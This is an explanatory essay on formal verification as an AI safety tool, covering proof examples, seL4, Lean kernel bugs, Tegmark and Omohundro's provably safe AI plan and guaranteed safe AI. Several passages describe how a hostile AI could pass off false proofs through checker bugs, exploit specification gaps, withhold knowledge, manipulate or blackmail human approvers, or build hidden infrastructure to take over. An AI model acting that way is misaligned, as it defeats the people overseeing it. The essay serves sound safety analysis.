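# The limits of formal verification as a safety tool for AI

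## What a formal proof of safety says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers describe both the system and the requirement in mathematical terms, then produce a proof that the system as described satisfies the requirement. A computer checks the proof step by step. The method developed in computer science and chip design, where people have applied it to processors, compilers, cryptographic code and the cores of operating systems. More recently, some researchers have proposed using it to keep advanced AI safe, and others have replied that it cannot do that.

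Many researchers fear that AI systems more capable than people could permanently end human control, and nobody could then fix the fault and try again. Test results alone offer little assurance against this. As Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), testers can miss a dangerous behaviour, and a system that detects a test can behave well until it ends. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proof is the only path to controllable general AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a wider family of proposals, called guaranteed safe AI, in which a quantitative guarantee holds relative to an explicit model of the world.

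### The parts of a proof

A water tank with an electric heater illustrates all the parts of a formal safety proof. Suppose the water must never get hotter than 50 degrees. The specification is the exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Here, it is that T(n) ≤ 50 for every n, where T(n) is the water temperature at step n.

The system is the controller, a small program that takes a reading at each step and switches the heater on only if the reading is 48 or less. Its surroundings are the heater and the water, and the world model describes mathematically how they respond to the controller. The model has two lines: with the heater on, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees per step, and with the heater off, it does not rise. The words "at most" let the model cover a heater at full power, a weak heater, a cold day and a leaky tank. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation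 because it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so what is safe in the model is safe in reality.

Finally, the description assumes that the water starts at 50 degrees or below and that the reading equals the true temperature. The proof then uses induction, showing that the property holds at the start and that if it holds at any step, it also holds at the next.

- At the start, T(0) ≤ 50 by assumption.
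- Now suppose T(n) ≤ 50 at some step n. If T(n) is 48 or less, the heater may be on, and the next temperature is at most 48 + 2 = 50. If T(n) is above 48, the reading is above 48 too, so the heater is off and the next temperature is no higher than T(n), which is at most 50.

In both cases the temperature ends at or below 50 degrees, so the tank never exceeds 50 degrees, however long it runs and whatever permitted temperature it starts from.

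A program that checks such a proof is called a verifier. The word also covers programs that compute a bound for a given system, specification and world model without anyone writing a proof first. The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for the proof to hold in practice, including the sensor, the wiring, the compiler that turned the controller's code into machine instructions, and the proof checker. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) also includes the specification in the trusted base. Developers often review the specification by hand and then assume it is correct, and the proof starts from that assumption.

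Every result in the field has the same form as the theorem about the tank: if the assumptions hold and the system is as described, then the property holds. Sometimes the property is a probability, for instance that the chance of overheating in a year stays below some figure, but the result is still conditional. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Checking whether the assumptions are true of a particular tank in a particular cellar requires measurements.

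### Testing, model checking and theorem proving

An engineer tests the tank by filling it and starting it at 20 degrees, then at 35, then at 50. If the water overheats, she has found a fault, but if it doesn't, she has learned only that it did not overheat in those three runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) called testing very effective for showing that bugs are present and hopelessly inadequate for showing that they are absent. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception. When a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them is a proof.

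Tests can also support a statistical claim. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. That conclusion is a little too strong, since a car that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure. It also applies only under the same conditions, so if other drivers get used to the cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the old figure may no longer hold.

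Model checking is a method based on the exception for finite inputs. If the tank's temperature takes only whole values, a program can start from every permitted temperature, follow every change that the world model allows, and look for a state above 50. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) describes the general technique. An algorithm decides whether an abstract model of a design satisfies a specification in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". If the property fails, the algorithm returns a run that shows how. For example, if someone had typed 49 instead of 48 in the heater's controller, the model checker might return the run 47, 49, 51, which an engineer can easily read. The drawback is the number of states. One tank with whole temperatures from 0 to 50 has 51 states, but ten such tanks have more than 10^17 combinations, and real designs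 have far more than ten components.

Theorem proving does not require a finite number of states. The induction above works for any temperature, including fractions, because it relies on the rule instead of a check of each state. But someone has to find the proof, which can be hard for larger systems. Often, the fact that a property holds at one step is not enough to prove that it holds at the next, and much of the work is finding a stronger property for which it is. In *The Birth of Model Checking*, Clarke quotes his and Emerson's 1981 complaint that building proofs is tedious and takes a good deal of ingenuity. Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq do part of the work. A person, or now often an AI system, writes the proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step.

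The best-known example of what proof offers over testing in practice is seL4, a microkernel (the small, privileged core of an operating system) with about 10,000 lines of verified code. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification since the developers completed the main proof in 2009. The project also reports small defects over those years in every class of unverified code around the kernel, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change. Some tests exercise the code that the proof assumes is correct. Others run verified code to check whether the specification matches what the developers intended.

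### A correct proof and a tank at 51 degrees

Now suppose the sensor reads one degree low. When the water is at 49 degrees, the sensor shows 48, and the controller, working exactly as written, switches the heater on. One step later the water may be at 51.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that the reading agrees with the water temperature. It uses this assumption to infer that when the water is above 48, the reading is also above 48, so the heater is off. The assumption is false for this tank, so the theorem does not apply to it.

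Once somebody knows about the fault, they can easily fix it by lowering the threshold to 47 and assuming only that the sensor never reads more than one degree low. The heater can then be on only when the true temperature is 48 or less, so the water again stays at or below 50. But the new proof also depends on an assumption about the sensor, and it no longer applies if the sensor drifts by two degrees. A test might have caught the problem sooner, because it would have used the real tank and sensor, and a second thermometer would at some point have shown 51.

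### Four places where a proved system can still do harm

The sensor is one weak point among several. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the maintainer of a widely used Python testing library, describes four levels with a substantial gap between each and the next: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation, and reality. The heater proof has a similar list of weak points. A system with a correct proof can still do harm because of its specification, its world model, a mismatch between the mathematical description and the physical device, or the checker that approved the proof.

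The specification "never above 50" permits a controller that never switches the heater on, so the proof can be valid while the water stays cold. This difference between what was written down and what was wanted is the specification gap. Fonseca and colleagues found an instance in IronFleet, a verified system for keeping copies of data consistent across several servers. Its specification did not guarantee that the system carries out each request exactly once, so a duplicated network packet could cause a request to be carried out twice without violating anything its developers had proved. Part of a program may also have no specification at all. In 2026 AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a data-compression library, with a theorem that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes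 an attack on it with over 105 million runs on mutated inputs, which found that a 156-byte archive could crash the program. The flaw was in the part that reads archive headers, which no theorem covered.

More proof does not close the specification gap, because every proof starts from a specification. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which describes a security component built on seL4, assumes that seL4's specification captures the intended property, and calls this an inherent limitation of all verification against a specification. People can review and test a specification, which is often much shorter than the code, but they must also ask whether it covers enough. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) acknowledges that its theorems show that the code computes the right results, but not whether an attacker could learn a secret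 from, say, how long the computation takes.

The world model can be wrong even when the specification is right. A heating element stays hot for a while after the current stops, so the water may warm by another half a degree, making the line "with the heater off it does not rise" false. This difference between the world model and the world is the model gap. Chapar, another system that Fonseca and colleagues examined, ran an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. One duplicated packet was enough to let a user see a reply without the request that had prompted it, which Chapar was built to prevent. Even a proof that extends to the circuits relies on a model of the world. *Granite* (2026) uses machine-checked proof to remove a processor's circuit design from the trusted base, but the trusted base still includes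 a model of the external world.

The faulty sensor belongs to the third place, where the device differs from its description. It could equally count as part of the surroundings, which would make its fault a model gap, but the assumption needs checking wherever one chooses to draw the line between system and surroundings. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what a match between device and description involves for a real kernel. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level ARM code are correct, that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. It also leaves out some 1,200 lines that run at start-up. Further work can shorten this list. For some processors, the compiler no longer has to be trusted because a tool now checks its output. The project's developers accept, however, that some assumptions about the physical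 world will always remain, and they give the example of a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. In lean-zip, the mismatch was in the Lean runtime, the supporting C++ code on which every compiled Lean program depends. The same attack showed that the runtime could be made to allocate about 23 bytes for a far larger amount of data, but it revealed no memory errors in the verified code itself.

A formal proof of safety also depends on the program that checks it, and that program can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a bogus refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean and an independent checker, Nanoda, both accepted it, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. The refutation exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the release notes that Lean (2026) issued with the repair, a malicious program could use this bug to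 make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, and Kumar's demonstration also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda. With such a bug, someone could "prove" the tank safe under a controller that never turns the heater off. The checker also has its own trusted base, which for the proof checker Rocq includes the compiler, the operating system and the hardware it runs on (*Pre-QED*, 2026).

For people who check their own honest proofs, this is probably the least worrying of the four places. The seL4 developers tell readers who doubt the proof to worry instead about the assumptions on hardware and low-level code, which they consider much more likely to cause trouble. In September, Lean's developers closed three more routes to a false proof (Lean 2026). All three needed deliberately constructed input, and the developers say they matter for proofs from an untrusted source. A proof that an AI system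 supplies about its own safety would come from such a source.

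## Tegmark and Omohundro's case that only proof is enough

In September 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who runs an organisation called Beneficial AI Research, published *Provably safe systems*, a manifesto on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. They argue that people can stay in control of AGI by allowing powerful machines to do only what someone has proved safe. Their subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". In the text they are a little more careful, writing that it is likely the only way to avoid existential risk and may be the only guaranteed solution.

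Only a proof gives a guarantee, almost by definition. Tegmark and Omohundro also make the bolder claim that nothing short of a guarantee is enough, and they rely on a premise about adversaries to support it.

### An adversary that finds every flaw

Most work on AI safety tries to make a model's behaviour fit human preferences. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this valuable but inadequate, because somebody will always run a model without the safeguards. They cite a language model that Meta shared with academic researchers, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) leaked within a week. Another of their examples is an anonymous hacker who altered a different open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. So they borrow the "security mindset" from computer security, which means designing a system on the assumption that a capable opponent is trying to break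 it. The opponent might be an AGI or a person using one.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety against an opponent of this kind. Suppose that, through a programming mistake, an electronic lock opens for one 64-bit code that nobody ever issued. A tester who tries a billion random codes per second would need almost 600 years, on average, to hit it, and ordinary users are very unlikely to enter it by accident. But an attacker who can read the program can find the line that compares the codes and type in the number. A statistic such as a million miles without an accident rests on the assumption that dangerous situations arise by chance, which fails when an adversary looks for them.

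Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGIs to be at least as good at finding vulnerabilities as the best human hackers. If no proof of safety exists, they think it very likely that a malicious AGI will find a vulnerability and use it, citing Gödel's completeness theorem in support. They accept that a system could be safe without anyone having proved it, but the people who depend on it would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake. In *Provably Safe AI*, a December talk, Tegmark (2023) said more bluntly that trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent opponent, and that the harm has to be physically impossible.

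The same premise raises the standard for proofs. The water tank overheated because its sensor read one degree low, and an adversary would look for such a sensor or make one. Omohundro accepts this in the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, an essay he wrote with Ben Goldhaber in 2024. Engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, he says, but someone who tampers with a beam's manufacture can make those models false, so the formal models must also cover the weak points in their own assumptions. He also says that any formal security claim holds only against a specified class of attackers. For the most critical infrastructure, he wants that class to include every agent that obeys the laws of physics. A proof about software alone could not meet that standard, which is why the plan extends to chips, machines and institutions.

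### From proved code to proved devices

The plan's broadest term is "provably compliant system", which covers any hardware, software, social arrangement or mixture of these that provably meets a formal specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. George Necula proposed the idea in the 1990s for fairly modest properties, such as type safety, which rules out errors like treating text as a number. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the program and does not need to know who wrote either. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use the method for much richer properties, since machine learning may find proofs too complex for people to create.

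Proof-carrying code gives no protection if another computer will run the program without the proof. The plan therefore adds provable contracts, which are rules that secure hardware enforces. Before a device acts, the hardware checks that the action complies with a formal specification. The idea generalises the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes a payment when certain conditions hold. A provable contract could govern a drone, a robot, a factory or a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. The hardware might check a digital signature, the proof attached to a program, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

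Tegmark and Omohundro call a device under such a contract provably compliant hardware. Its owner could no more run a forbidden program on it than build a perpetual motion machine. A court, by contrast, can punish someone for breaking a contract but cannot make the breach impossible. This all assumes that an attacker cannot secretly open and alter the hardware.

One of their examples is a GPU that works only while it receives a steady "drip" of digital tokens. A regulator would issue tokens to an approved project, which would pass them to its chips. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut the project down by issuing no more. Other contracts could give an AI program an expiry date or confine it to a certain place, provided that the chip has a clock or a location sensor that nobody can fool.

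People also need a way to change the rules, so Tegmark and Omohundro propose provable meta-contracts, which place formal constraints on how people create or modify other contracts. One might define the voting procedure for an update, and another might require every contract to obey local law. At the highest level, they imagine a meta-contract that encodes basic human values and that all other contracts must satisfy. Basic human values are harder to state exactly than a voting procedure, and Tegmark and Omohundro list as an open problem which principles can be made precise enough for this purpose.

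### Which work stays with people

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the production of proof-carrying code into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithm and the knowledge that the task requires.
2. Write the specification that the code must satisfy.
3. Generate code that meets the specification.
4. Generate a proof that it does.

People have traditionally done all four steps. Machine learning already does the first better than people for many tasks, such as translation. The third and fourth are hard. People managed both for the seL4 microkernel, but only with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort", and they want AI to take over both. People would still do the second step, with AI helping to make sure that nothing important is missing. An AI could write the code and the proof, but people would still be responsible for the proof checker and would not let an AI write it.

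People must still write the specification, and nobody knows how to write "don't drive humanity extinct" in a formal language. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that many valuable requirements are easier to specify. They say it is quite easy, for example, to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They would begin with computer security, blockchains, private communication and critical infrastructure.

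Tegmark and Omohundro recount that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000, as an example of how badly people protect infrastructure. The example also illustrates the specification gap. A proof that a missile launches only when someone enters the correct code would have been valid even with eight zeros as the code. To rule that out, someone would also have had to specify that the code must be hard to guess.

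The result of the first step is usually inside a neural network, and Tegmark and Omohundro think large networks are too messy to verify easily. They expect powerful deployed systems to be mostly conventional programs. They argue that networks learn better than other methods because training can improve them through many small adjustments, but that once training ends, ordinary code could run the same algorithm just as efficiently. An AI could write that code directly, or a second AI could study the network and extract the algorithm from it. They admit that an AI may need to reach AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late.

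Omohundro agrees that directly proving properties of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, is unlikely to be practical. For networks that nobody manages to translate, he would use a gatekeeper, a checked component that stands between an untrusted AI and its actions and allows only those shown to meet the specification. Nobody then needs to understand how the AI works, as long as everything it does in the world has to go through the gatekeeper.

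### Why a proof from an untrusted AI can count

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can accept a safety proof even from a machine they fear. Finding a proof is hard, but checking one takes little work, and the check does not depend on who found the proof. Tegmark likes to compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so searching them all is slow. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2^40 strings of length 40, about 1.1 trillion. If someone can split the problem into two parts, each with a proof of length 20, there are only 2^20 + 2^20 strings to try, about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at suggesting such splits.

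The checker only reads a given proof from beginning to end and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The paper's example is a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. It is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. It can check any proof in ZFC, the set theory that can serve as a foundation for nearly all of mathematics.

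An untrusted AI might supply a new controller for the water tank, along with a proof that the water never exceeds 50 degrees. If the controller switches the heater on at 49 degrees, the proof must establish that 49 + 2 is at most 50. The checker rejects that step, however intelligent or persuasive the AI is. If the AI cannot find a valid proof, its controller does not run, and the worst result is a cold tank. Nobody has to read the proof, even if it is a million pages long. Tegmark and Omohundro add that an operating system could remember which programs it has already checked, so that it checks each one only once.

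The strongest part of Tegmark and Omohundro's case is that a proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author wanted. But the people who rely on the proof still have to trust the checker, and a hostile AI could look for bugs like those Ramana Kumar exploited. A short checker is a sensible defence because people can read 300 lines closely, but it runs on a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor that are all far larger.

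A hostile AI could also exploit the specification gap by supplying code that meets every written requirement but causes harm the requirements don't rule out.

### A virus attack, stage by stage

Tegmark and Omohundro use a scenario from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic AI risks to show how the parts would work together. In it, a terrorist group wants to release a deadly virus over a crowded area and uses AGI at every stage.

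The group first asks a biochemical design system for the virus's DNA, its protein shell and the steps for making it. Under the plan, such a system would produce only designs provably safe for humans. The group could try to run its own unrestricted design program, but the GPUs in data centres would run only programs certified as safe. Buying new chips would not help, since chip plants would sell only GPUs with provable safety checks.

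If the group obtained a design anyway, it would need to hire a laboratory to make the DNA, and the synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety. The drones meant to spread the virus would not fly without one either. After the attack, the group would want many bots to spread its message on social media, but accounts would need a "proof of humanness".

These checks differ greatly in difficulty. A GPU could accept only certified programs by checking a digital signature, which computers already do all the time. Proving that a molecule is safe for humans is much harder because it requires a mathematical description of what harms a human body.

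The group needs a design, the DNA and a way to spread the virus, so a single working check that it cannot avoid would stop the attack, which is a real strength of the scheme. But the group does not have to defeat any proof if it can find equipment that does not require one. With an open model on an old GPU, a second-hand synthesis machine and a home-made drone, it could complete every stage up to the release of the virus, and the bots come only after that. The scheme therefore depends heavily on how many such machines remain.

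### Standards, old machines and the wait for a disaster

Tegmark and Omohundro call for global industry standards that limit what code powerful hardware and operating systems will run. They compare this to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy experts that a drug meets safety standards before selling it. For AI, society would again agree on the standards, but enforcement would be automatic. The law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware runs only code with a proof of compliance.

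Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. On the cost, they note that the world's economic output in 2023 was about $105 trillion and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, which is nearly half of that output.

Existing technology would have to be replaced. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro expect AI to rapidly replace today's insecure software with proved versions, but they say replacing hardware is a much larger project. They also want new, formally designed versions of money, contracts and voting. One reader replied that even with powerful AI help, this would take something like a Manhattan Project lasting five to ten years. Omohundro answered that AI systems would do most of the work and that the biggest unknown was how people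 would respond.

Another reader doubted that anyone would accept the loss in performance. Omohundro had written that an AI should not act in a dangerous setting unless it can prove its proposed actions safe. The reader thought this requirement was almost certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every potentially dangerous use. This is a serious problem for a plan that needs everyone to join, because those who stayed out would gain an advantage over those who joined. A legal mandate could remove that advantage within one country, but a global mandate would need rival countries to agree.

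Goldhaber and Omohundro do not rely on a pause in AI development to provide the necessary time. They consider a pause unstable, since China or another country could press ahead. When a reader objected that even a temporary pause can help, Omohundro said he would welcome one and had signed the open letter asking for it, but he expected a short delay at best and wanted to use the time to build provable systems.

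Tegmark and Omohundro argue that societies tend to respond to a threat only after it has hurt them, so researchers should have plans and small working demonstrations ready for a "warning shot", such as an AI-powered attack that brings down a power grid. In 2024 they quoted a prediction market that gave a 29% chance of a warning shot before 20 October 2026. They may well be right about the politics, but this plan fits badly with their paper's premise that a more intelligent adversary will find and use every flaw. If that premise is true, nobody can count on the first disaster being small enough to learn from.

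### AI outside the verified infrastructure

Omohundro has explained in online discussions that, to protect infrastructure, he mainly wants to model systems formally and design them so that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break them. If the hardware that AI runs on were protected this way, people could set hard limits on an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself.

In August 2024 a reader replied that this would be a partial solution at best, because proofs about other people's chips would not stop an AGI from building its own infrastructure. An AGI that wanted to take over could build in a hidden place, underground or even off the planet, and use self-replicating factories to produce whatever it needed.

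Omohundro agreed that hidden AI could be a huge problem. He said that he had designs for a final state of the world that would guarantee peace and abundance, but that they require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. He thought the risk would be highest before the world reached that state, and warned that the transition could involve great hardship and loss of life.

He also suggested that countries could look for hidden AI by installing large networks of sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation. Governments that would never accept ordinary surveillance might agree to these sensors in a treaty. He added that he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.

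This reply is a large concession, because it means the guarantee in the paper's title is available only when coverage is complete. Until then, each proof protects a particular device, and the most dangerous actors are those who use other devices. Goldhaber and Omohundro make the weaker, more defensible claim that every enlargement of the "formally safe zone" makes an AI takeover more difficult. On that view, verification is useful long before everyone adopts it. But it then works like other security measures, by making attacks harder, and is no longer obviously the only path.

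Omohundro takes up part of the problem in a later essay, *Regulating AGI*. He observes that people have free access to untracked computers and open models, so nobody can police everything that runs on them. He points out that most harm comes from what a model does in the world, and proposes checks at that point. Social media sites, email providers and cloud companies could require a reliable record of where a model or its output came from, and makers of drones and robots could block control by any AI without such a record. This would protect users of the participating services, but an AGI with its own factory would not need those services.

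In the essay, Omohundro also rejects the common proposal to keep a human in the loop who approves an AI's actions. He thinks people are too slow for this and that an AGI could manipulate, bribe or blackmail them. He would have people define the rules in advance and provable contracts enforce them.

### From the manifesto to a messaging app

Both men have kept to the general plan, but some of their later statements are more modest. In his December 2023 talk, Tegmark proposed making AGI illegal unless it has provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. A quantitative bound allows a small probability of failure. The following year, he and Omohundro joined Dalrymple and 14 others in writing the paper on guaranteed safe AI.

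By late 2025, Tegmark was asking developers not to deploy their most powerful networks at all. In another talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes using these networks to learn, then extracting what they have learned into verified software. In this method, which he calls "vericoding", a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the code and the proof. In his group's tests, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a verification language, but on only 27% in Lean. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger share of their knowledge as code, which would make more capable AI easier to control. He offers no proof, and the adversary premise gives some reason to doubt that a hostile system would export its knowledge honestly. Checking the proof would still catch code that violates the specification, but it would not reveal knowledge that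 the system withheld.

The largest practical result so far is Signal Shot, a project to verify the encrypted messaging app Signal. The organisers announced it at a workshop in Paris in April 2026 (Cryspen, *Software Verification in Lean*, 2026). Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes it as a joint effort with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation to verify both the Signal protocol and its implementation in the programming language Rust.

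*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026), a set of slides from the workshop, lays out the stages. In the first, one team describes the protocol and its possible attackers mathematically and proves security properties, for example that an attacker cannot read a message. Another team translates the Rust functions into Lean and proves that each meets its specification. The second stage has to connect the two, because proving an abstract protocol secure does not protect users if the app does something else. Later stages cover managing sessions and combining several protocols.

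The work follows the division of labour from 2023. People write the specifications and AI agents can write the proofs, which Lean then checks. People still read the proofs, but to see whether others will be able to maintain them. The Beneficial AI Foundation's software also lists every axiom and every gap in a proof, with a reason for each, so readers can see what they are taking on trust. The foundation's *Formally Verifying* describes a related project, the verification of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal and the anonymity network Tor both use.

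Signal Shot addresses one of the easier problems on the 2023 list, end-to-end encrypted communication. It is a good test of whether people and AI can specify and prove important software, but it does not test provable contracts or chips that run only proved code, which have less of a track record.

One of the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested in 2024 was a provably unpickable mechanical lock. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a sceptic who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offered to bet up to 10,000 dollars at ten to one that nobody would make at least three such locks by the end of 2026. Omohundro, who does not bet, said he was arguing that such projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted the bet. He later put his chance of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to begin within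 six months and none had.

Software verification has moved faster, though not as fast as they hoped. In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro described a favourable scenario for 2025 in which groups would adapt Meta's Llama 4 model to generate verified replacements for existing code, and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. In April 2026 the slides from Paris still included a call for volunteers to help write specifications and proofs for Signal, one function at a time.

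## The case for bounded guarantees relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with 15 others, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, takes a more modest position than the 2023 manifesto. It proposes that the developer of a dangerous AI system show quantitatively that the system is acceptably safe according to an explicit model of the world.

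Dalrymple and colleagues take their standard from aircraft, nuclear plants and bridges. They cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers learned to calculate the risk of collapse, without proving that collapse was impossible, and society could then decide how much risk to tolerate.

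### How the parts fit together

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many possible outcomes. The specification has to encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to provide the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

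An appendix puts this into symbols:

- A policy π describes how the AI behaves. It takes everything the AI has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes.
- A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1.
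- A verifier V computes or estimates that score and returns a set of possible values, V(π, m).

The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies within a set of values that people have declared permissible.

For the heated water tank, the score could be the chance that the water exceeds 50 degrees at some point in a year, and the owners might tolerate anything up to 1%. If the verifier returns a range of 0 to 0.2%, the controller can run. If it returns 0 to 3%, the controller cannot run, even if the true chance is only 0.1%, and the developer has to find a better proof or a better controller.

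The world model returns a set of distributions because engineers face two kinds of uncertainty. They may know that the heater's switch sticks in the "on" position in at most one year out of 500, and they can put that probability into the model. But they may have no probabilities for how much hot water the household will use, so the model allows any amount, and the verifier must find a bound that holds for every pattern of use. If nothing else can go wrong in the model, that bound is 0.2%. Dalrymple and colleagues would often treat human behaviour in this second way, since a model that predicted people accurately would itself amount to an AGI.

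In operation, the verifier uses the world model to work out what could follow from each action or plan the AI proposes. The AI may propose anything, but only verified proposals get through. Older schemes for "boxing" a powerful AI instead tried to limit its channels to the outside world, for example to a text screen.

### Proofs, bounds and estimates

Nora Ammann, another co-author, answered the main objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She distinguishes several kinds of guarantee, which differ in strength and in how hard they are to obtain.

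A yes-or-no proof shows that a statement is true in the model, for example, that two subsystems never operate at the same time. The tank example used this kind of proof.

Ammann's example of a bounded guarantee is that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 degrees while it operates. If the bound is sound, the true chance in the model may be far lower than 1%, but it cannot be higher.

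A convergence guarantee is weaker. It establishes that a calculation would approach the right answer if it ran for long enough, but the current estimate may be wrong. Suppose the tank in the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of overheating each year, and a program estimates this chance by simulating year after year. After 1,000 simulated years, there is about a 90% chance that no overheating has occurred, in which case the estimate is zero. More computation would eventually correct this, but someone who needs an answer today does not know how far off the estimate is.

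Dalrymple and colleagues place verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests are near the bottom, and methods that only converge are at levels 6 and 7. A level 8 verifier can also calculate how much of the space of possibilities remains uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound bound, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough, which rules out the usual ways of testing AI models. They rate world models and specifications on similar scales, and a project can be strong on one scale and weak on another, so even a level 9 proof gives a poor guarantee if the world model is poor.

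### The charge of promising zero failures

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, wrote that most of its advocates believe in proofs that "can effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world. Ammann quotes him and replies that this sets up a false choice between complete certainty and rough estimates with no guarantee.

Dickson's charge misreads the 2024 paper, because a bound of 1% allows some chance of failure. Even when a verifier proves that the chance of failure is zero, Dalrymple and colleagues specify that it is zero "relative to the world model". In the model, the water in the tank with the faulty sensor had no chance of exceeding 50 degrees, but the real water reached 51.

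The charge does fit parts of the earlier work, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's comparison with a perpetual motion machine and Tegmark's demand that harm be physically impossible. Omohundro still holds a similar view, and maintained in a comment under Ammann's reply that any approach that works against powerful AIs must use formal methods.

The 2024 paper is not entirely consistent either. Dalrymple and colleagues argue in the abstract for the "necessity" of their approach, but later recommend a portfolio of methods and concede that there may be other routes to a quantitative guarantee. The modest version is easier to defend, and Ammann adopts it, claiming only that the approach deserves serious investment.

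### A backup that can always take over

Dickson also objected that guarantees would hold only over short periods. Ammann answered that a short period can be enough. Her best example is a design called black-box simplex, which combines an advanced controller that nobody needs to understand with a simple baseline controller. The advanced controller runs only while the baseline controller could still take over and keep the system safe.

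The tank illustrates this if its heating element stores some heat. While the heater is on, the water warms by at most 2 degrees per step. In the first step after the heater switches off, the water may warm by 1 more degree, and after that it does not warm. The advanced controller is a neural network that times the heating to save money. The baseline controller keeps the heater off.

A state is recoverable if the baseline controller could take over at once and keep the water at or below 50 degrees from then on. If the heater has just been on, the water must be at 49 degrees or below, to leave room for the stored heat. If the heater has already been off for a step, 50 is low enough. Each step then goes as follows:

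1. The network proposes to have the heater on or off.
2. A checker uses the world model to work out the worst state that could result.
3. If that state is recoverable, the proposal goes through.
4. If it is not, the baseline controller takes the step instead, and the heater is off.

The network is allowed to turn the heater on at 47 degrees, because the water will reach at most 49, but not at 48. From 48 degrees, the water would reach at most 50, which is still within the limit, but the stored heat could then take it to 51, and the baseline controller could not prevent that.

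The tank is now safe for as long as it runs, by the same kind of induction as before. It starts in a recoverable state. Each recoverable state leads to another, because either the checker approved the step or the baseline controller took it. In every recoverable state, the water is at 50 degrees or below. So checking one step ahead is enough to guarantee safety, however badly the network behaves. Ammann describes a version that checks at least two steps ahead, so that there is still time to switch.

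Ammann adds that with this design nobody has to specify safety as a whole, because the advanced controller only has to keep the system recoverable. This seems to overstate the benefit, since a state counts as recoverable only if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from that point on, and somebody still has to define "safe". The design does remove the need to prove anything about the neural network.

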